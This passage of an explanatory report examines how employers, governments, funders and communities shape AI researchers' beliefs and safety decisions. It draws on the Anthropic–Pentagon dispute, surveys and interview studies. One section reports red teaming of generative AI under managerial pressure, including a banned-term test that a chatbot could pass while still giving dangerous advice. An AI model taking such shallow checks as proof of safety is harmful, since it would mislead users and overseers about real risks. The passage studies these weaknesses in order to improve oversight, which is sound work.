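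TechRadar reported that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given Anthropic until Friday 27 February to provide full access. Tom's Hardware reported that a $200 million contract was at stake. Amodei published his refusal the day before the deadline. President Trump then announced that the government would remove Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. In a later statement, Anthropic repeated that military decisions belong to the military and that its only concerns were the two exceptions. Amodei also apologised for an internal post, leaked to the press, that he had written within hours of these announcements.

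There is a good argument for the Department's demand. Elected politicians and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would have to track which tools they could use for which lawful purpose. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has not kept up with what AI can do. He also accepted that the Department may choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another supplier. It is harder to say whether the Department should punish a company beyond ending the contract.

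The threats were incentives, not attempts to persuade Anthropic's staff that the two uses were acceptable, and in this case they did not produce the behaviour the Department wanted. But $200 million is a small sum for a company that, by Amodei's account, had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The same threat might have worked on a company that got most of its income from the military.

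Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to refuse. If roughly 31% of its researchers would threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, giving in could have driven away people who are very hard to replace. The refusal would then be partly a response to pressure from its own employees. Amodei's stated reasons could still be sincere, since a chief executive can believe in a policy that also helps him keep his staff.

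The Department may have more influence through its choice of suppliers. If it buys only from companies that accept any lawful use of their AI, all its suppliers will agree with it, even if it has changed no one's mind. Engineers who want to do military work will join those companies, and those who object will avoid them. After some years, each company's culture might seem to have caused its policy, even though customers had chosen companies by their policies and engineers had chosen employers the same way.

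A customer can also influence a supplier before they have any dispute. Anthropic had built custom models for national security agencies and, Amodei wrote, was the first frontier company on the government's classified networks. His statement uses the Department's preferred name and calls American troops "warfighters", a word that also appears throughout the funding calls Widder and colleagues studied. He may have chosen these words only because his readers in the Department would like them. If engineers at Anthropic say "warfighters" among themselves, that would be better evidence that the customer has affected how they think.

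### The Chinese state

China's government is more open about wanting to shape researchers' values. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan called for new university programmes in AI, closer ties between civilian and military research, and ethical norms for the field. Like American defence grants, such a plan can draw people into a subject without changing their beliefs.

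The Chinese government tries to shape students' beliefs directly through teaching. Undergraduates have to take courses in Marxism and the Communist Party's political thought. In 2020 the Ministry of Education told universities to include political education in ordinary courses too. Engineering lecturers were to teach professional ethics and encourage students to serve the country through technology. Harvard similarly puts ethics sessions into computing courses, though the content is very different and in China the state decides it.

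The economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) found unusually strong evidence that such teaching can work. The Chinese government designed new school textbooks to influence pupils' political views and introduced them in different provinces at different times between 2004 and 2010, so students of nearly the same age had used different books. Among about 2,000 students at Peking University, those who had used the new books trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. Pupils had not chosen their textbooks, so selection is unlikely to explain the difference. Some students may have been careful about what they told researchers, but both groups had the same reason to be. The study measured general political attitudes, and views on AI could be harder or easier to change.

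Chinese ethics rules apply to AI research as well as to products. In 2021 an official expert committee issued norms for AI developers, which include protecting privacy, treating people fairly and keeping systems under human control. Since December 2023, universities and companies that do sensitive AI research have had to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must also review certain projects, including algorithms that could sway public opinion. On paper, this is stronger than the NeurIPS checklist, because reviewers can stop a project before it begins. The review also serves the state's interest in controlling what people say. Another 2023 regulation requires public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", so engineers have to build filters for political content whether or not they approve.

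In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers who had taken their first degree in China trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies more than those who had studied in the United States did. They also trusted Western technology companies more, so part of the difference may be greater trust in institutions generally. They rated the importance of managing US–China competition over AI at 2.26 out of 3. Researchers with American degrees gave it 1.90, a difference that could be due to chance, and those with European degrees gave it 1.59. Like researchers overall, they were generally most opposed to military work on autonomous weapons and least opposed to work on logistics.

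Very few respondents were doing research in China, so these figures mostly describe people who had left the country. Someone who studied in Beijing and works in California may have emigrated because she disliked her government, or her views may have changed after she arrived, so her answers are weak evidence of what her former classmates at Alibaba or Tsinghua University believe.

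## Whether people in AI companies think differently, and why

If AI companies change what their employees believe, those employees should hold different views from similar people who work elsewhere. They do seem to differ on how fast AI will advance, but company researchers closely resemble university researchers in which of AI's harms worry them most.

Such differences could arise in several ways. Employees may have held a belief before they applied (selection) or picked it up from colleagues (socialisation). They may have used AI systems that outsiders haven't seen. Or they may believe what suits them financially, since many own shares in their employer.

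### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations for 2030. Park's Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives further details from the full report.

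| Answer | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | over 50% | 5% of workers |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

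The researchers also entered each person's answers into an economic model. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its staff in every department and did not weight their answers. Staff could skip a question, but only members of the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% of the public did so, depending on the question, and the percentages leave them out. If the same was true of the Nobel question, only 31% to 34% of all the adults asked expected such a discovery. Public opinion was also changing, and when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share expecting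 such a discovery had risen from 39% to 44%.

Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues think that the two groups have the same idea of how the labour market works but differ in their experience of AI. Staff who simply believed whatever helped to sell AI might be expected to play down job losses, but those who predict them are also agreeing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate many office jobs.

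To find out how a company affects its researchers' views, it is better to compare them with others in the same field than with the public. Anthropic's employees differ from the average American in education, age and occupation as well as employer. AI saves a programmer more time than it saves a nurse, so the two will have different expectations of it wherever they work. People in the AI field also tend to be more optimistic than the public, even outside the companies. The Pew Research Center surveyed the American public and AI experts, including academics. The summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Pew's Eileen Yam about these surveys calls the gap between public fears and insiders' optimism "night and day".

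### Company and university researchers

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers around the world in June and July 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers in an online repository since 2020. About 7.6% started the survey, and 4,260 gave usable answers. Of these, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government.

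Researchers in every sector described in their own words what worried them most about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Company and university researchers differed by only a few points on most questions.

| Answer | Company researchers | University researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
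| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work | 43% | 47% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The team sorted the worries into 51 categories, and with that many comparisons, two or three would pass the usual test of statistical significance even if the sectors were identical. The differences on hype and the environment seem to pass a much stricter test, with a p-value of 0.00002. But the paper gives the same figure for an unrelated comparison about privacy, so at least one of these figures may be a copying error.

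Researchers' views about where AI is heading mattered more than where they worked. About half thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable. Of this group, 2% worried most about hype, compared with 10% of those who disagreed.

Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. The two sectors did not differ much on whether most people understand those risks, or on whether computer scientists understand them best. The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), describes researchers generally as having a "deficit model" of the public, meaning they think people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. Researchers in both sectors seem to share this model, but those at companies are more inclined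 to think the public's ignorance leads to too much fear.

Financial interest could explain this, because public fear is bad for business. But company researchers may also have seen safeguards work, and people who think the public is right to worry may avoid working for AI companies. The answers on hype are harder to explain by financial interest, since people with shares to sell gain from hype. However, some respondents used "hype" to mean exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated promises.

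The survey shows little about frontier labs in particular. Its company researchers could work for any firm with an interest in AI. Invitations went only to people who had published, and many of the people who build the largest models now publish little.

### An earlier comparison of values

Before ChatGPT existed, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) compared AI practitioners with the American public in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They recruited a sample of 743 people that matched the US population, 755 online workers of the kind who label data for AI, and 175 practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, 140 practitioners remained.

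Each participant chose the five values they considered most important for AI from a list of 12. In the representative group, 76% chose safety. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than that group did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. When asked about specific systems, such as one that predicts whether a bank's customers will repay their loans, practitioners rated most values as less important than the public did.

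Jakesch and colleagues also found that women and Black people gave most values higher ratings. There were fewer of them among the practitioners, which accounted for about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings. About 52% of practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this gap accounted for about 27% of the difference over fairness. An employer can't change anyone's race or sex, so the 15% reflects who enters the field. The political difference may also reflect time at university or at work, where people's politics can change. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict different priorities, which counts against the idea that technical training alone changes them.

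The researchers recruited most of their practitioners through an open call on Twitter. People who answer a call about ethics may care more about fairness than their colleagues do, so the real difference over fairness may have been smaller than they measured.

### Inside the frontier labs

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that lab researchers were more confident than academics about automating AI research. They also asked about the culture of each group. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

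All seven lab researchers said that their colleagues regularly discussed whether AI could improve itself. One said that leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. Academics described the opposite pressure. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that academics take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance. Universities may teach people to sound sceptical, which could explain some of the gap between labs and academia. Students who keep quiet to avoid ridicule may privately agree with the labs.

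The lab researchers also described selection, saying that "deep believers" often join frontier labs from academia. Anthropic's history is consistent with this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and that most of the early staff came from the community of people worried about AI risk. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 would therefore have found colleagues who already held similar views before working there.

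By November 2026, Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If they are right, much of the early agreement came from hiring people who already agreed, and teaching newcomers has not fully replaced that. Five people are a small sample, though, and the former employees may have left because they disliked how the company had changed.

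Departures do not always make a lab's remaining staff more alike. People who doubt that AI will advance quickly may leave out of boredom, while those who expect very rapid progress may leave out of fear. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 and later spoke at a protest outside its offices, where demonstrators demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. His departure probably removed someone who expected rapid progress. Departures for such different reasons may partly explain why the four former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views.

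### Do insiders know more?

One former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the labs had seen how fast AI was improving and, every couple of years, had watched a new set of objections turn out to be wrong. If that experience explains their confidence, an academic who shared it would agree with them.

Anthropic's employees use AI far more than most people do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different people, because differences in talent or background can't explain the rise. Staff therefore had good reason to say that AI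 saved them time, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the gap in growth forecasts.

But unreleased models probably don't explain the whole gap. If they did, staff should have rated AI's current abilities much higher than the public did, but the two groups gave similar answers. Experience may still matter, since people who have watched several generations of models improve may have a better sense of how fast AI is progressing. Most of what Wilmers and colleagues describe is heavy use of AI, which other companies can copy without access to unreleased models.

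To test whether experience with AI agents explains the gap, researchers could survey software engineers at other companies who use agents as heavily as Anthropic's staff do. If 85% of them also expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, experience would explain most of the gap and working at Anthropic very little. If only 50% did, researchers would have to look for another cause. Waiting until 2030 will show who was right, but not whether they learned it at a lab, because some may have joined already believing it.

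### Do they believe what pays?

Some of the more sceptical people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that labs depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Anthropic published its staff survey about five weeks before its shares began trading. The finding that 91% of its staff expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries suits a company about to sell shares. But the survey could also put investors off, because it links more capable AI with higher unemployment, which could lead to stricter laws.

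A company's motive for publishing a belief is different from an employee's reason for holding it. Staff may sincerely overestimate AI because they have had little reason to look for evidence that they are wrong. Their belief may also have led to their financial interest, if they bought shares in the company, or accepted shares instead of a higher salary elsewhere, because they already expected AI to succeed.

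Anthropic could separate these possibilities better than outsiders can. It could compare employees who do the same job and joined in the same month but received different numbers of shares, and it could question the same people before and after they sell. If their forecasts become more modest after selling, money was probably influencing them, although people who have become doubtful are also more likely to sell. Surveying every newcomer in their first week would show how much of the 91% was there on arrival.

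Academics have financial interests too. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about AI that improves itself because they fear losing funding. A professor whose grants support a rival approach also has a reason to doubt that today's methods will succeed.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different account of how closeness to a technology affects belief. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he argued that the people who build a technology are less certain about it than people one step away. The engineers knew which tests had gone wrong and which assumptions they had used to calculate a missile's accuracy. Managers and officers committed to the missile saw mostly the final figure and were more confident. People further away, such as supporters of bombers, were also doubtful. MacKenzie called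 this pattern the certainty trough, after the dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

If the theory holds for AI, the researchers who train a model and the people who distrust AI companies should both have more doubts about the model than the company's sales staff, investors and enthusiastic customers do. Someone who wants to know how reliable a model is would then have reason to be wary of confident executives and to talk to the people who tested it.

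O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports this theory, because the researchers' views were more varied and uncertain than the public debate led by a few powerful voices. But they did not compare researchers by how close they were to building the technology, and varied views don't show that individual researchers are unsure, since people who disagree can each be certain. On one question about training data, 25% of the British public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. That question was about policy, though, and people can be sure what the rules should be while being unsure how a model works.

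The interviews by Field and colleagues seem to contradict the theory, because the lab researchers were closest to the most capable models but were more confident than the academics. Perhaps this is because MacKenzie's engineers were judging a missile they had built, while the lab researchers were predicting what future systems would do. They could have many doubts about the current model and still be confident that the next one would be better. Academics who favour other approaches also resemble the supporters of bombers, who should be doubtful according to MacKenzie's theory.

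Anthropic's staff survey could provide a better test, since it covered every department. If MacKenzie is right, the company's salespeople should be more certain than its researchers. But to test this, Anthropic would have to ask employees how probable they think an event is. The 91% who said they expect a discovery by 2030 could each put the chance anywhere between 51% and 100%. And because staff had no "don't know" option, the survey cannot show whether they or the public were more uncertain.

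### The AI safety community

The community that supplied most of Anthropic's early staff has its own culture. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Effective altruists came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers to humanity. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the "epistemic culture" of the wider AI safety community, meaning how it produces knowledge and decides what counts as knowledge.

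"Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" describes four activities that spread the AI safety community's ideas: online community-building through career advice and forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might read on a careers site that preventing an AI catastrophe is one of the most valuable jobs available. She posts an argument on a forum such as LessWrong, where members vote on it. She learns to express her beliefs as probabilities, because that is how members argue. She enters an essay competition judged by respected members, and a win helps her get a grant. By the time she applies to a lab, people who share most of her assumptions have judged her work at every stage. Much of the community's charitable money has come from one funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which grew out of effective altruism.

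This resembles the way benchmark papers shape machine-learning students. Self-selection is probably stronger here, since few people regularly use a forum about human extinction unless the subject already worries them. According to the abstract of a talk on the research at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, this culture fuses members' moral convictions with their claims to knowledge, and their ideas will continue to influence public debate because members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

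Ahmed and colleagues examined how the community operates but did not track whether members changed their minds over time. Their description fits both a community that persuades people and one that brings together people who already agree. Financial interest could also influence members' views. A researcher who lives on grants for preventing an AI catastrophe would lose her income if funders decided that the danger was small.

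### Is the community too insular?

Critics say safety researchers talk mainly to each other. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. This helped them avoid some of academia's problems, but they may also have lost some of its strengths. A reader of Transformer added that this insularity makes them bad at speaking to outsiders, because they rely on raw technical papers and abstract calculations about billions of future lives.

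Ahmed has gone further. According to the description of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency", and that much of it is rooted in American fear of China. On this view, each warning makes the next seem more reasonable, and members mistake the number of warnings for evidence. This could happen in any close group, but to show that it had happened here, a critic would need to find warnings that rested only on earlier ones.

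Insularity may also affect what people mean by AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining the field simply as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition is in tension with the tendency of many safety researchers to describe the field in terms of catastrophes caused by future systems. A researcher who reduces bias in a hiring program would be working on AI safety by the simple definition, but may not feel welcome at the AI safety community's events.

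The UCL survey shows that the community's priorities were unusual among AI researchers in 2024. Only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. The total is at most 12% even if we include every answer about controlling AI, superintelligence, human disempowerment and safety in general. But respondents could name only one worry, so a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction may still have named misinformation, because it is already happening.

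There are several good replies to the charge of insularity. If academics ridicule a subject, people who want to study it have to meet somewhere else, so universities may share the blame. The central worry is also older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, before online forums existed, that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. A belief that spreads through forums and prizes may still be true, so critics have to answer the arguments for it.

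Safety researchers also disagree publicly about whether to build AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals compete on safety too. Coxon and Anthropic's founders all took the danger seriously enough to leave a job over it, but reached opposite conclusions about whether to build the technology. Their shared background may still help explain why neither side doubts that AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone.

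Regular argument with outsiders may not change many minds in an insular group. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 people who were worried about extinction from AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. Both groups' estimates of the risk changed little, so reluctance to change one's mind about AI risk is not unique to the safety community.

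## How targets, pay and division of labour shape decisions at work

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still release an unsafe product together. For example, an engineer might want another week of tests, but her manager has promised the product by Friday, her next pay review will count what she has released, and she assumes that the safety team will catch anything serious. The safety team assumes that she has already checked. They all mean well, and more conscientious people in the same jobs might still release the product on Friday.

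Researchers have mostly studied these pressures by interviewing staff at technology companies, few of whom build frontier models. The interviews are better evidence of how the pressures work than of how often they lead to harm.

### Launch dates

Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for finding unfairness in AI systems. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) recall in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* that pressure for quick product releases discouraged people such as data scientists and product managers from raising ethical concerns.

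A warning can also come too late to affect a product. Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. One had written a paper on the limitations of a system that describes images, but by the time the paper was published, a product team had already built the system into new features to meet a quarterly target. Peer review often takes longer than a quarter, so the product team could have missed the warning even if it had been willing to act on it. Another researcher's team wanted to improve software that sorted everyone into two genders before releasing it, but felt pressure from a product manager to release it quickly.

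Late testing causes a similar problem. In red teaming, testers attack their own organisation's system to find its faults. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or were closely involved in it. Eleven described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described it starting just before release. Fixing a serious fault at that stage is expensive and delays the launch, so managers have a reason to hope that the testers find nothing.

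On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team, which was attacking the system, should let the engineers defending it win, because that would save trouble later. In a test of weather prediction software, the red team found that it could get into the system and pause the sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks, although the defenders had no way to fix the weakness.

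Each account comes from one person, and the managers might have described the events differently. A deadline can also be reasonable, since engineers can always think of one more test, and users who need a product lose something while they wait. The interviews show that a company can give its red team reasons to be lenient, but not how many of the rushed releases hurt anyone.

### What counts as good work

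Companies reward what they can measure, and it is difficult to measure a harm that did not happen. A team can report a million new users after releasing a feature, but someone who delays the release for a month to fix a fault can report only that it was late.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them worked on making AI fairer or more accountable, but 11 did so as volunteers outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that volunteers had trouble presenting this work in their performance reviews. Most interviewees said they had no measure that captured what their work achieved, which made it harder to get credit for it. Some thought misleading measures were a bigger threat than having none.

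A misleading measure can make a weak test look thorough. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass such a test and still give dangerous advice in ordinary words. Regulators can also distort behaviour. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst company and being the safest would make the product worse for customers.

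New employees have the most to gain from being agreeable. A junior researcher told Deng and colleagues about a face-swapping algorithm that people, especially those under 18, might misuse. The researcher had thought of the danger but did not mention it, because the manager was excited and nobody wants to be "a buzz killer", so the values this person had kept through university and hiring had no effect on the project.

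*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, by Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), found a similar gap. Most of the 51 people it surveyed said that their personal values strongly influenced how they developed software, but its interviews with seven practitioners found that organisational and economic pressures often limited how far people could act on their values. Both findings can be true if engineers follow their values in the choices left to them while managers make the larger ones. About half of the survey respondents worked in software development generally, so they may have faced different pressures from people who build AI. For her dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, who also described having to justify fairness work against deadlines, budgets and performance targets.

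### Responsible-AI teams without a veto

Many companies assign a responsible-AI team to find and reduce harms from their AI products. The team can warn a product manager but often cannot stop a release. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes such staff as "ethics entrepreneurs" who have to rely on personal influence because they have little formal authority. They take a personal risk each time they push a concern, and the study found that this risk may be greater for people from marginalised groups.

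Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, list three barriers identified by Ali and colleagues: product launches take priority, ethics is hard to quantify, and frequent reorganisations break up working relationships. Reorganisations matter a great deal to people who depend on influence. If a responsible-AI specialist spends a year earning a product manager's trust and the company then moves the manager to another team, she has to start again. If she had official power to delay a release, she would keep it after the reorganisation.

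Responsible-AI staff lack authority of their own, so they appeal to the threat of outside criticism. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Wang and colleagues asked 16 practitioners from 13 companies what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously, and all of them mentioned the fear of bad publicity. This fear helps most with problems that a journalist could discover and explain. It helps less with obscure technical faults, and it can backfire. One company doing responsible-AI work avoided any visible changes in case the press criticised them.

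Practical guides for engineers rarely address power in the workplace. Wong and colleagues examined 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual practitioners. An engineer might learn from a toolkit how to compare error rates between men and women, but few toolkits included advice for an engineer whose manager ignores the result.

Red teams can also be weak because they are small or junior. On a government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Even if interns find a serious fault, they are badly placed to tell a senior engineer that the system isn't ready.

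Rakova and colleagues discussed their early results at a workshop and recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto. This would help with the problem their interviewees described, but a team that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for successful products has a reason to refuse too often. Executives who dislike its decisions can also appoint more agreeable members or show it fewer projects. A weaker rule would let executives overrule the team only if they gave their reasons in writing, so that someone has to answer for the decision. Some frontier labs have also published safety frameworks that set conditions for release, which staff could cite instead of relying on influence alone.

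Most of these interviewees were volunteers who cared about ethics, and many were recruited through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Such people notice obstacles that their colleagues miss, but they may also blame company culture when a manager rejects a proposal for good reasons. Wang and colleagues found that companies rarely opposed responsible AI but neglected it when it competed with other goals. The product managers with whom the interviewees disagreed might have explained why those goals mattered.

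### Work that nobody answers for

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on interviews with 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that preventing it was someone else's job, usually in a different team or company. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability.

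Modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts, can make it easier for developers to pass responsibility to others. An engineer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, and can build one without knowing where it will end up. A power station's security camera might rely on a method from a university paper that volunteers turned into free software and a company then adapted to the station's equipment. If the camera wrongly identifies a visitor as an intruder, each contributor can blame another.

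Interviewees gave different excuses depending on their place in the chain, but even those closest to the users held somebody else responsible. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, didn't check them for bias because they were only demonstrations, and he expected the client who deployed the finished service to take final responsibility. Further along the chain, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, since this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

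Adding people to check a product can make it less safe if they rely on each other to find faults. Suppose a team that feels responsible for spotting a fault has a 50% chance of doing so. If five such teams checked independently, they would all miss the fault only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if each team relaxes because four others are looking, and its chance of spotting the fault falls to 10%, all five will miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), compared with 50% for one team that felt responsible.

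Company researchers and product teams divide responsibility in much the same way. Several researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed thought that product teams should deal with any harm from their research, because product teams decide how to use it. One researcher could not find out whether a product team would adopt her work, because of non-disclosure agreements between teams. It would be unfair to blame her for failing to predict its effects. The product team may also not have known about weaknesses that she could easily have explained.

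*No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, a company may be unable to identify anyone who must answer for a harmful result. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), citing Widder and Nafus, describes how people take responsibility only for the components they control. A frontier lab that trains a model and runs its own chatbot has fewer gaps in responsibility between companies, but it could still have gaps between its own teams, and with other businesses that build products on its models.

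Division of labour also has advantages, since nobody can be an expert on data, security, law and child safety at once. Widder and Nafus did not compare the safety of products built in different ways, so their interviews can't show that less divided work would be safer. In a few cases, though, contact with the people affected changed what an engineer did. One woman's team had a client that wanted to track garment workers by camera. She watched the client's videos, and may have been the only person on the team who did. They showed people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the software would report them for taking a break. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away.

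### Why companies abandon AI projects

One sign of how much weight ethical objections carry inside companies is how often they stop projects. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examined 91 cases of abandoned AI systems from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Ethical concerns contributed to the decision in 81 cases, but about 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them, often after public criticism.

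They then surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should stop. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases. Lack of resources and organisational problems were each a factor in nine, and ethical concerns in only three. Most respondents said that their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build a system.

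The two sets of cases differ partly because of how they were collected. A database of controversies will mostly contain ethical problems, while a project to summarise software notifications may not raise any. No respondent listed an ethical concern about the five projects that continued, so the survey doesn't show managers overruling moral objections. One respondent had warned that a system for reading property leases would make things up, but the client wanted AI. The survey does suggest that staff rarely stop a project on ethical grounds before release, and that cost may be a more persuasive argument. For example, an engineer worried about privacy might have more success by estimating what a lawsuit would cost.

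### Shares and judgement

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which gives them a direct interest in the launch date. If an engineer owned shares worth $2 million and a three-month delay reduced the company's value by 5%, the delay would cost her $100,000. Her shares could also make her more careful, because a scandal would lower their price too. But the price reflects only harms that the company expects to pay for, through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter laws, so shareholders lose nothing from a harm that nobody can trace to the model.

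She does not have to be dishonest for this to affect her decision. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence less strictly because it supports a conclusion they want to reach. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident. They assigned one student in each pair to the injured person's side and the other to the defendant's, and rewarded students for accurately predicting how much the judge would award. When students knew their side before reading the documents, those on the injured person's side predicted about $18,600 more than their opponents did. The gap was about $6,900 among students who learned their side only after reading.

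Both groups had the same interests when they made their predictions, so the difference probably arose while they were reading. An AI researcher who receives shares when she joins a company has a stake in the outcome whenever she reads test results. The company could reduce this effect by having staff decide, before they run a test, what result would delay a launch.

Working for a company may bias people's judgement even if they own no shares in it. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged whether the accounts in five ambiguous cases followed the rules. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to approve its accounts. A safety tester who is actually paid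 by the company that built the model has a stronger reason to be lenient than these auditors, who only imagined being hired.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may not stop it from biasing advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 when the guessers knew how they were paid. Guessers who knew this discounted the advice, but not by enough. Some advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the expected distrust, or because they felt the warning made exaggeration fair. A lab that discloses that its safety researchers own shares could therefore still mislead people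 about how safe its models are.

These experiments involved students and auditors. The interviewers who studied AI staff asked about deadlines, rewards and roles, but did not set out to compare people with larger and smaller shareholdings. The claim that shares affect safety decisions at AI companies is therefore a plausible inference. Researchers could adapt the auditing experiment by giving AI staff the same ambiguous safety results, and telling half that the model belongs to their employer and half that it belongs to a rival. If staff were more willing to release the model when told it was their employer's, loyalty or financial interest would be the likely reason. Comparing people with different numbers of shares would help to distinguish between the two.

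### Who controls the company

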